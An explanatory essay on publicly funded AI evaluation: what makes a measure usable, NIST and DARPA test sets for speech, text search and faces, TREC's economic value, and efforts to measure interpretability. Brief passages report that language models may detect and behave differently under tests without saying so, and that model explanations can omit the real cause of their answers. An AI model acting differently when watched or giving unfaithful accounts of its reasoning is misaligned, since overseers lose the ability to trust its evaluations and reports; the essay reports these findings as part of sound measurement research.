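# Publicly funded measures and datasets for AI traits that have no usable test

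## What a usable measure is and when one is missing

Laws and government policies call for AI systems that are robust, interpretable, fair or otherwise trustworthy. Each of these is a trait, meaning a property of an AI system that a policy addresses. Before an agency can buy, approve or forbid a system because of a trait, someone has to find out whether the system has it, and to what degree. For many traits, no accepted test exists. One proposal is for governments to fund the missing tests and the data they need.

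*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) describes the situation this proposal starts from. An official wants to know how robust a model is, or how interpretable its outputs are, but can't find an established measure that is usable.

That official may well find plenty of tests. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, published a framework for managing AI risks. Burtell and Toner (2024), in *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, counted 11 adjectives under "trustworthiness" in the framework, including "safe" and "explainable", and dozens of links to methods in its accompanying playbook. They found no standard for which method to use when, or for what result is good enough. They compared this with drinking water, where a regulator can enforce safety only after working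 out what might make water unsafe, how to detect it and how much of it is acceptable. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a long list of contaminants, each with a detection method and a permitted concentration, and the research behind that list took decades. Burtell and Toner grant that the comparison has limits, since software that processes housing applications should not face the same tests as software that spots wildlife in camera images.

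The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) reported that most tests covered accuracy and similar quantities, while consistent tests for wider social effects such as bias were lacking. A likely reason is that evaluators who choose automated grading come under pressure to test things a machine can grade, and so replace what they cared about with a convenient stand-in. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

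### The basic terms

A measure is a defined procedure that turns a system's behaviour or internals into a number or grade for a trait. One example is giving the system a fixed set of 1,000 questions with fixed instructions and reporting the percentage it gets right. An expert's impression after an afternoon with the system is not a measure, because it doesn't come from a defined procedure. A usable measure is valid, repeatable, affordable to run and informative enough to support a decision.

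GSM8K, a popular test of mathematical ability, has most of the parts of a usable measure. It consists of grade-school word problems, such as how many loaves a baker sells in a day if she sells twelve in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. The problems are the dataset, a collection of examples for testing a system. Each problem's known correct answer, here 18 loaves, is the ground truth. A scoring rule gives a point when the system's number matches it exactly. This makes GSM8K a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

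A measure is valid if its score reflects the trait it is said to measure. GSM8K is supposed to measure reasoning, but a system also has to read the problem and do the arithmetic, so one that reasons well but multiplies badly will score too low. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K as the worked example in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks. They judged GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but were more guarded about treating its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". Only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid for what its makers claimed.

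Repeatability means that the same test on the same system gives the same score, within a known margin, whoever runs it. A company that hosts a language model may compress it to save money, or configure it wrongly. According to the International Network's guide, such changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that total scores hardly reveal. Two laboratories testing nominally the same model can therefore get different results. The margin is also often unknown. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of benchmarks. To help address this, NIST's report AI 800-3 presents a statistical model that estimates how accurate a system would be on questions beyond those in the test, and how uncertain that estimate is. The report applies it to 22 language models and three benchmarks. Still, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*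 in early 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies, in a model's training data. If someone posts GSM8K problems and solutions on a website, and a developer later trains a model on that page, the model may reproduce memorised answers instead of working them out. The usual defence is blind test data, which the tester withholds from developers so that they cannot train on it. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI wrote 600 chemistry questions in partnership with a NIST centre, and that the company's head of policy stressed that models must never have seen them. NIST also runs blind tests itself, on a platform that Kelley covered in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (July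 2026).

In September 2026, an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The NIST centre that tests AI systems opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

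### Robustness and interpretability

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. These two cases call for different tests. Changed conditions include a dirty lens, a new hospital's scanner or, in Burtell and Toner's example, a rainstorm for a self-driving car trained and tested in fair weather. Nobody chooses these conditions to do harm, so a tester can collect samples of them and, as Whittlestone and Clark suggest, compare accuracy across environments.

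Someone who wants to fool a classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, can search through thousands of small alterations for one that works. A system might therefore label nearly every randomly blurred picture correctly and fail on nearly every picture that an attacker has prepared. An average over random samples is little help in measuring resistance to attack, and any score that comes from attacking the system depends partly on how good the attack was. A policy that only requires "robust" systems doesn't specify whether they must withstand random changes or deliberate attacks.

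Interpretability is how far people can correctly understand why a system produced its output. Here too there is more than one thing to measure. Some researchers study the numbers inside a neural network and try to establish what each part computes. Others try to explain a single output, such as why a bank's software refused a particular loan. Success at either does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a researcher may know what a few hundred components do and still be unable to explain why the software refused that loan.

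A measure of interpretability also needs to name an audience and the task that audience has to carry out. The applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, the bank's auditor wants to know whether the software is using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the engineer wants to find the faulty part. The explanation "Your income is too low" may help the applicant but is useless to the engineer. A chart of the network's activity would probably help the engineer but be useless to the applicant.

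The word "correctly" matters as well, because people can find a wrong explanation clear and convincing. A survey that asks whether they feel they understand the system measures their satisfaction, not whether their understanding is correct.

### How a measure can be missing

Some traits have no agreed definition. Developers test for "harmlessness", for example, but people disagree about what counts as harm, so two careful teams can build tests that rank the same models differently. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measured, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

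A trait can also have an adequate definition but no ground truth. In the refused loan example, the software produces an explanation, but a tester can't mark it right or wrong because no answer key lists the real reasons. Evaluators grade answers to other open-ended questions with a rubric, a set of written criteria for each grade, and often have another language model apply it. The International Network's guide advises checking these automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. That works where experts can recognise a good answer, but it is much less clear who could judge whether an explanation gives the real reason for a neural network's decision.

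In other cases, people know what to measure and how to score it, but nobody has collected the examples. Whittlestone and Clark cite speech recognition for regional accents. A tester can score the software simply by counting the words it gets wrong, but this requires recordings of people with those accents and correct transcripts.

Scores that do not repeat are a particular problem in robotics, where floors, lighting and objects differ from one laboratory to the next. Whittlestone and Clark note that results from different labs are hard to compare directly. If one lab's robot picks up 80% of the items on a shelf and another's picks up 70%, the second robot may still be better, because its shelf may have been harder to pick from. Trials are also expensive, and the hardware breaks.

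Contamination can spoil a measure that used to be good. Models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination. They add that contamination tends to happen even when developers act in good faith. A benchmark can also stop being a good measure without any leak if a field spends years improving its methods against it, because the methods that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark.

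Finally, a score may be repeatable and uncontaminated and still not predict how a model performs in real use. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that results on those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Scores may also fail to predict real use because recent language models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. According to the International Network's guide, a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

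Public money would help with some of these more than others. A government can pay people to record accents, or to write new questions and keep them secret, and be fairly confident of getting what it paid for. Establishing a missing ground truth may take years of research that could fail. When the definition is in dispute, someone has to make a choice that other people will object to, even with funding.

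### Two classifiers in fog

An invented example shows how such a choice can be part of what looks like plain measurement. A port authority tests two classifiers for recognising ships in camera images. On ordinary photographs, classifier A labels 92% correctly and classifier B 90%. In fog, A drops to 55% and B to 80%, which reverses their ranking.

If each percentage came from its own random sample of 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from sample to sample, would be about 1.3 points in clear weather and 2 points in fog. Chance could therefore easily explain A's lead, but not B's.

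Which classifier is better overall depends on how many days are foggy. If *p* is the share of foggy days, and every day counts the same, then A's overall accuracy in per cent is 92 − 37*p* and B's is 90 − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/27 (about 7.4%), or about 27 foggy days a year. By this rule, a port with ten foggy days a year should pick A, and one with sixty should pick B.

But perhaps not every day should count the same, because ships may be more likely to collide in fog, which would make a mistake then more serious. The port could look only at the worst condition, which favours B. Or it could define robustness as the drop in score from clear weather to fog, which is 37 points for A and 10 for B. But this definition can favour a worse classifier. A third classifier that scores 70% in both conditions has a drop of zero, so it would count as the most robust of the three, although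 B beats it in clear weather and in fog.

No one has defined "fog" either. It could mean thin mist or fog thick enough to hide the bow of the ship, and the pictures could be taken in fog at this port or taken in clear weather and edited with software. The port may also want to test for snow, darkness, or a smuggler who repaints a hull to fool the camera. More testing can't determine which conditions to include, so someone at the port, in a ministry or on a standards committee has to choose them and decide how much each one counts, ideally before anyone takes the photographs.

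## Government test sets for speech, text search and faces, 1980s to 2019

From the 1980s onwards, US agencies paid for and built test sets for speech recognition, text search and face recognition. All three fields already had systems that people wanted to compare, but no agreed way to compare them.

### Speech recognition

In the 1960s US funders lost confidence in research on computers and human language. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, chaired an advisory committee that concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Most federal funding for it then ended. In 1969 Pierce published a letter attacking speech recognition researchers for building recognisers and showing them off, but rarely running experiments from which others could learn. DARPA, the US defence research agency, still paid for a five-year speech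 programme in the 1970s, but its teams worked on different tasks with different vocabularies, which made it hard to tell whose methods were better. After the programme ended, DARPA did not fund a successor for most of a decade.

When DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s, it paid for one set of recordings and transcripts for every team to use. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, held back some recordings for testing and scored the transcripts the teams' systems produced. The first test took place in March 1987, and at least four more followed by the end of 1989. Research organised around shared data, a shared score and an independent scorer later became known as the common task method. It let DARPA programme managers check whether the funded research was making progress without relying on the teams' own demonstrations.

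The score was the word error rate. NIST's software lined up the system's transcript with one that a human listener had written, then counted substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). With *S*, *D* and *I* for these counts and *N* for the number of words in the human transcript, the formula is:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

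Suppose a caller says "please show me all the flights from Boston to Denver" and the system returns "please show me all flights from Austin to the Denver". The system has dropped one "the", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and added a "the" before "Denver". That is one error of each kind, and the caller spoke ten words, so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%.

This count needs a rule for lining up the words. Counting "Austin" as one deletion plus one insertion, instead of one substitution, would raise the rate to 40%. An early version of NIST's software gave each substitution a penalty of 4 and each deletion or insertion a penalty of 3, then chose the alignment with the lowest total. One substitution therefore had a lower penalty than a deletion plus an insertion, which totaled 6.

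Word error rate ignores how much an error matters. Missing "the" does no harm, while mishearing the city as "Austin" sends the caller to the wrong place, yet each error adds ten points. Systems also did worse in real use than on the tests, by a factor of two to four according to one rule of thumb in the field. Still, the score was easy to compute, and two laboratories with the same transcripts would get the same number. DARPA and NIST kept it while they made the tasks harder, moving from a vocabulary of about a thousand words to telephone conversations and then broadcast news. In 1998 NIST gave participants three hours of news recordings, and one task required systems to finish in less than ten times the length of the audio.

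### Text search

Text search had a similar problem around 1990. Research groups tested their systems on small collections of documents and scored them in different ways. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how Charles Wayne of DARPA asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to help build a large test collection for one of DARPA's own programmes. Harman persuaded DARPA to let everyone use it and proposed a workshop where groups could compare results. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992. Its collection held about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection commonly used before.

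Harman did not have to invent the basic design, which Cyril Cleverdon had worked out at Cranfield in England in the 1950s. In TREC's main task it works like this:

1. NIST gives every team the same documents, such as newspaper articles and government notices.
2. People working for NIST write queries, usually 50 a year, each with a description of what would count as a relevant document.
3. Each team runs its system and returns a ranked list of documents for each query.
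4. NIST takes the top of every list, typically the first 100 documents, and merges them into one pool per query without duplicates.
5. A human assessor, usually the person who wrote the query, reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not.
6. NIST scores each list by how many relevant documents it contains and how near the top they are. Any document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

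Assessors judge only a pool of documents for each query because they could not read the whole collection. Judging 750,000 documents for 50 queries means 37.5 million decisions, which at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 150 years of full-time work. If 30 systems each contribute their top 100 documents to the pool, the assessor has at most 3,000 to read for a query.

Pooling misses any relevant document that no participating system ranked highly. If a query has 200 relevant documents and the pool catches 140, a system that finds 70 of those 140 appears to have found half the relevant documents, when the true share is 35%. This matters less for comparing the systems that took part, which are all scored against the same incomplete list, than for scoring a later system that finds some of the other 60 documents, because those are counted as mistakes. The risk is greatest for a method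 unlike those that formed the pool, such as one that matches meanings where the others matched words. Researchers can check for this by removing the relevant documents that only one system contributed and rescoring that system. On TREC's early collections, most comparisons between systems held up under this check, although the pools had clearly missed many relevant documents.

TREC coincided with fast progress in text search. Rowe and colleagues cite researchers who ran successive versions of their search system, SMART, on the original 1992 collection and found that its results improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year until 1997. That doesn't establish how much of the improvement would have happened without TREC.

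### What TREC was worth

NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International to put a value on TREC. They argued for public funding on the grounds that companies build too few large test collections, because the company that builds one pays the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit. To estimate TREC's benefit, they compared what happened with a scenario in which neither NIST nor anyone else created a similar programme.

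They had hoped to ask researchers how much time TREC had saved them, which is how earlier studies of NIST programmes usually worked. But researchers couldn't say what they would have done without it. Rowe and colleagues therefore used a bidding game. The survey software calculated a dollar amount and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to the respondent's organisation. After a "yes" it offered a higher amount, and after a "no" a lower one. The amount was

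*Y* = (*M* + *N* × *R* × *V* × *P*) × *X*

where *M* is a yearly membership fee for an organisation that supplies such data ($200,000 for companies, $20,000 for universities), *N* is the number of staff working on search, *R* is the share of them whose work the respondent knows, *V* is the yearly cost of one such employee (about $146,000), *X* is the number of years the organisation has used TREC, and *P* is a percentage that starts at 50% and moves with the answers.

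For a company with ten search researchers, all known to the respondent, and ten years of using TREC, the opening amount is about $9.3 million. If the respondent says no, *P* falls to 25% and the amount to about $5.7 million. The amount is $2 million when *P* is zero and about $148 million when *P* is at its maximum of 1,000%. Respondents could name their own figure only if they rejected the lowest amount or accepted the highest.

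The survey drew 404 responses, and the estimate used the 93 from people at US organisations. Their answers added up to $105 million in benefits between 1992 and 2009. The total rises to $153 million if organisations that had not answered gained as much per dollar of research spending. Rowe and colleagues then discounted benefits and costs at 7% a year to 1991 values, which gave $53.3 million in benefits and $15.9 million in costs. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 3.35, or 5.07 with the organisations that had not answered included.

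The undiscounted cost of running TREC is $41.7 million in the study's text but $29.0 million in its table. The table is almost certainly right, because the funding sources listed in the text add up to $29.1 million, and a working paper by Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also gives about $29 million.

The benefits are much less certain. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that many people probably answered because TREC had helped them, and that the opening amount in a bidding game can pull the final answer towards it. Companies account for $90 million of the $105 million, and their reported yearly benefit jumped from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that a few large firms dominate the total. Assuming that nobody would have built a substitute in 18 years also raises the estimate. However, the ratios leave out the benefit to people who use search engines, which lowers them.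 Survey answers implied that TREC had saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours of searching, but this figure relied on researchers' guesses about how much faster search had become and how much of that was due to TREC, and Rowe and colleagues sensibly left it out of the calculation.

NIST's presentation of TREC has quoted the finding that each dollar brought "at least $3.35 to $5.07" in benefits. "At least" is too strong for a survey like this. But even if every organisation that didn't answer gained nothing, the respondents would have had to overstate their benefits more than threefold for TREC to have lost money. So the study is decent evidence that TREC was worth its cost, though it only weakly supports any particular ratio.

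### Faces

Until the early 1990s, most groups working on face recognition tested their programs on their own small sets of photographs. In 1993 the US Department of Defense began the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme, which collected more than 14,000 images of about 1,200 people. Some of these people came back months later for new pictures, so the tests could cover changes in appearance. Developers received part of the collection, and the organisers kept the rest as blind test data.

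The Face Recognition Vendor Test, which tests commercial products, followed in 2000, and NIST took over running it. Developers submit finished algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs from government files. In 2018 NIST reported on 127 algorithms from 39 developers and found that software had become 20 times better since 2014 at finding a matching photograph in a database.

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The operator sets a threshold, and scores at or above it count as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. One-to-one tests check whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many tests search a database for a face.

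Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. IBM responded by updating its system. Whittlestone and Clark point out that the audit built on a dataset and a method of analysis that NIST had developed earlier. Buolamwini and Gebru also found that about 80% of the people in a government face benchmark from 2015 had lighter skin, which is one reason they made a more balanced set.

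NIST published its own large study of demographic differences in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) lists the gender-guessing studies among its motivations, but points out that they were often misread as evidence about face recognition. Those studies tested guessing gender from one picture, which is a different task from deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

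The NIST team ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits and border crossing photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

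Earlier academic studies had often missed the difference in false positives because they adjusted the threshold for each group until the false positive rates were equal, and then compared false negatives. Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone, so that adjustment removes a difference that people would experience. At a single threshold, for example, 1 in 100,000 comparisons of different people might give a false match in group A, and 1 in 1,000 in group B. Grother and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and reported both error rates.

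People still disagreed about how serious the differences were. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, stressed that only four of 116 algorithms exceeded a 1% false match rate for any group on mugshots. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes relative gaps of more than a hundredfold alongside absolute gaps often below 1%. Which kind of gap matters depends on the use. In the example above, a stranger from group B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlocking someone's phone, which the owner may accept. If police used the same threshold to search a million photographs of people in that group, they could expect about a thousand wrong matches, compared with ten for group A.

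In NIST's tests on an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, warned of the risk of false accusations. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives, so the gap is not inevitable. Grother and colleagues did not investigate what caused the differences, and they used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. They also observed that no one had formally specified how large a demographic difference is tolerable in any biometric application.

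NIST now runs its face testing continuously and has split it into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, for checking identity, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, for other analysis of face images. In the main tests, a developer can submit a new algorithm every four months. One update of the one-to-one results included first entries from Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom, and new algorithms from half a dozen returning developers (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). New entrants to the one-to-many test must first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). The demographic differences persist (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

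### Did shared scores narrow research?

Once a field competes on one score, work that doesn't improve the score becomes hard to justify. Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan made this complaint about speech research in their 1996 paper *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. A new approach usually starts out worse than one that many groups have tuned for years. A team that must show a lower error rate at the next evaluation therefore has a reason to drop the new approach early, even if it would eventually have done better.

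NIST's face tests are a small example of the general problem of measures becoming targets. From 2017 NIST gave developers of one-to-one algorithms figures on demographic differences, hoping they would reduce those differences. Grother and colleagues admitted that a developer's main incentive in the tests was still to lower false negatives overall.

The usual reply is that organisers can change the task or the score. TREC added tracks for spam, genomics, legal documents and video, among others. In 2019 NIST said it planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. Shared data also help people who aren't competing. Of the 93 US respondents in the TREC survey, 44 had used TREC collections for tasks that TREC never studied.

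The reply depends on the organisers' ability to keep up. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on text search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, because its collections were smaller than those search companies used. Seven years after NIST announced its new way of reporting, the demographic differences in face recognition persist. The criticism seems right about the effect of a fixed score on a field, but it is a weaker argument against shared tests that someone keeps revising.

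### Where the answers came from

In all three fields, correct answers existed and people could supply them. A listener can write down what a caller said. Government files already recorded which photographs showed the same person, so NIST staff did not have to match millions of faces by eye. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other images NIST used country of birth as a stand-in and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

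Relevance in text search is less clear-cut, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a document answers a query. TREC let one person decide, usually the author of the query. This convention is reasonable because the author knows what they were looking for.

The agencies therefore paid mostly for labour and organisation: people to record, transcribe, photograph and read, and someone neutral to score the results. The same money would not have bought an answer key for the refused loan, because no listener, reader or records office knows why a neural network rejected the applicant.

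## Attempts to measure interpretability, 2017 to 2026

The refused loan example has no answer key, even if the network is not secret. The bank's software reaches its answer by multiplying and adding many numbers, and an engineer could print all of them. But someone would still have to summarize the printout as a few reasons, and could get them wrong.

Asking a system to explain its own answers doesn't help much. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models began to choose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

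Researchers have therefore looked for other things to score. Some measure how much an explanation helps its readers. Others build models whose inner workings they already know and check whether an interpretability method can find them.

### Three levels of evaluation

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). The most demanding level uses real tasks and real users. For the loan software, the bank's auditors would review real files with and without explanations, and the tester would count how many improper refusals they caught. This comes close to measuring what a policy is meant to improve, but auditors' time is expensive, and the result may not hold for applicants or engineers. A higher count with explanations can also be hard to interpret, because the explanations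 may have given the auditors accurate information about the software or may only have made them read the files more slowly.

The middle level still uses people but simplifies the task, so members of the public can take part. For example, participants see an applicant's file and an explanation, and predict whether the software will approve the loan. This task is attractive because the tester can check each prediction by running the software.

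Such a study still needs a fair number of people. Suppose 60% of participants predict correctly without an explanation, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 70%. If each person makes one prediction, the study needs about 360 people in each group to meet the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power). A tester can easily find 720 online workers, but not 720 radiologists. A correct prediction also does not prove that the participant knows the reason for the decision. If poorer applicants mostly live in the same few postcodes, someone who believes that the software uses income will often predict its decisions correctly even if it uses postcodes instead.

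The least demanding level of testing uses a formula instead of people. A tester might count the branches in a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and treat fewer branches as more interpretable. A computer can do this thousands of times a day. But a tree with few branches scores well even if nobody understands its questions, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended such formulas mainly for kinds of model that had already done well in tests with people.

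Another common proxy is to blank out the parts of a photograph that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. But a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

In August 2016, DARPA, which had paid for the speech recognition tests of the 1980s, asked for proposals on explainable AI. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described measuring explanations as "a research challenge in its own right". It planned tests much like the three levels above: automatic checks that developers could run at any time, tests with paid online workers perhaps once a month, and more intensive tests with people once a year.

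Work began in May 2017 and lasted four years. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The programme received $11.1 million in the 2017 fiscal year, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26 million for 2020. Including that request, the total before the final year was about $73 million. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. Most of the money probably did not go to measurement, since eleven of the twelve teams were building systems.

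David Gunning, who created the programme, described its measures in a 2019 article with David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory. An automatic score would be convenient, wrote Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, but an explanation is effective only if it helps people, so measuring it takes experiments with people. Four of their measures concern the user:

| Measure | What a study records | In the loan example |
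|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, complete and useful the explanation is | The applicant says that the explanation was clear |
| Mental model | Whether the user can predict what the system will do in new cases | She correctly predicts the result of a second application |
| Task performance | How well the user does the job that the system supports | The auditor finds more improper refusals |
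| Appropriate trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to | The loan officer overrules the software mostly when it is wrong |

In one condition of the experiments, participants used the new system with its explanations. In another, they used the same system with the explanations switched off, so any difference between the two came from the explanations. A third condition left out parts of the explanation to show which parts mattered. In a control condition, participants used a leading system that could not produce explanations, to check whether building a system to be explainable made it worse at the task.

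DARPA originally planned to finish with something like its speech tests, with every team working on the same problems set by the evaluator. The organisers dropped this plan when they decided they would learn more from a variety of approaches to different problems. The evaluation team instead built a scoring system for the teams' user studies, which graded elements such as the task, the choice of participants and the hypothesis. The scores could show whether a study was well designed, but not whether one team's explanations were better than another's. The psychology team had also hoped to produce a computer model to predict how well an explanation would work. This would have given developers a low-effort proxy grounded in evidence about people, but building the model proved too difficult, and the team produced descriptive models instead.

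About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Matt Turek, who ran the programme from 2019, reported in July 2021 that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the system was wrong. Reading them also took mental effort, which could make people do worse. Turek gives no figures for these findings, although he gives accuracy figures for one image classifier to a tenth of a percentage point. The programme had no comparable figure for explanations because it had no common problems.

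When the programme ended, its managers still regarded user studies as the best way to assess an explanation. They thought that evaluators would often need several types of measure, and that much work remained before developers had well-established, easy-to-use measures. So the programme did not deliver a usable measure, but it did produce a sensible list of what to measure and a lot of experience with running user studies.

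### Liking an explanation and understanding the system

The Charles River team ran a study in which 22 people worked with a system that detected pedestrians. The explanations increased their trust in and acceptance of the system, but did not make them better at predicting what it would do. If the team had measured only trust and acceptance, the explanations would have looked successful. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction.

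More trust can even make decisions worse. If the loan software gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases, and a loan officer accepts 76 of those 80 and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, she decides correctly in 82 cases. If the bank then adds persuasive explanations and she accepts every recommendation, her trust rises from 90% to 100%, but she decides correctly in only 80 cases. This can happen even if the developer sincerely meant all the explanations to help her.

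Some convincing explanations have little to do with what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network. When they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, some of the methods still produced nearly the same highlights. A map that outlines a bird looks right to a person, but if it looks the same after this replacement, it can't be explaining what the network learned about birds.

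DARPA's programme also had better results. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists similar images to explain a system that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. In another study, people who went through a structured review of an AI's decisions, modelled on the US Army's after-action reviews, were better at finding flaws in its reasoning than people who did not. Unlike satisfaction surveys, both studies scored people on something they could get wrong.

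### Models with a known mechanism

In a planted-answer test, researchers supply the missing correct answer by putting a known feature into a model, then score whether a method finds it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on what the parts of a network compute, describes two ways to build a model with a known mechanism. The simpler one starts with a short program, such as one that counts the letters in a word. Software then translates the program into a network that carries it out exactly.

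The other method, interchange intervention training, trains an ordinary network to use a chosen mechanism. Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and the builders want one group of its neurons to hold the sum of the first two. They run the network on 2, 3 and 4, where the group should hold 5, and on 6, 1 and 2, where it should hold 7. Then they copy the group's activity from the second run into the first and train the network to answer 11, which is 7 + 4, instead of 9. After training on many such swaps with different numbers, the builders can be fairly sure where the network stores the sum.

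Many interpretability methods look for a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. If the network's builders planted the circuit, a tester can count how many of its parts a method found. But *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, points out that hand-crafted circuits perform fairly simple tasks, and that researchers have usually tried a new method on only one or two tasks and models. *MIB* compares methods on several tasks and includes ordinary language models. One task is to complete sentences like "Ruth and Omar reached the station, and Omar handed the tickets to", where the right answer is "Ruth".

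Nobody planted a circuit in those ordinary models, so the tester needs another score. The usual one is faithfulness. The tester keeps the proposed circuit, replaces the signals everywhere else in the network (for example, with signals from a different sentence), and checks how much of the behaviour survives:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is how strongly the model favours "Ruth" over "Omar", and "nothing" means the tester has replaced every signal. If *m* is 4 for the whole network, 3.4 for the circuit and 0 with every signal replaced, *F* is 0.85.

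*MIB* also tests whether methods can find where a model stores an intermediate value, like the sum in the example above. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, re-express a network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On this test they did no better than the baseline of using the network's neurons unchanged. A method trained on examples with known intermediate values did best.

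The faithfulness score assumes that a circuit works as before when the signals around it are replaced, but the parts of a circuit respond to those signals. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to circuits that researchers had identified by hand in language models, and to benchmark circuits with known mechanisms, to produce pairs of equal size. They found that the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well could get the higher faithfulness score. A better search method does not fix this, because a search for the highest score may pick the worse circuit. The test with grey holes in photographs has much the same weakness.

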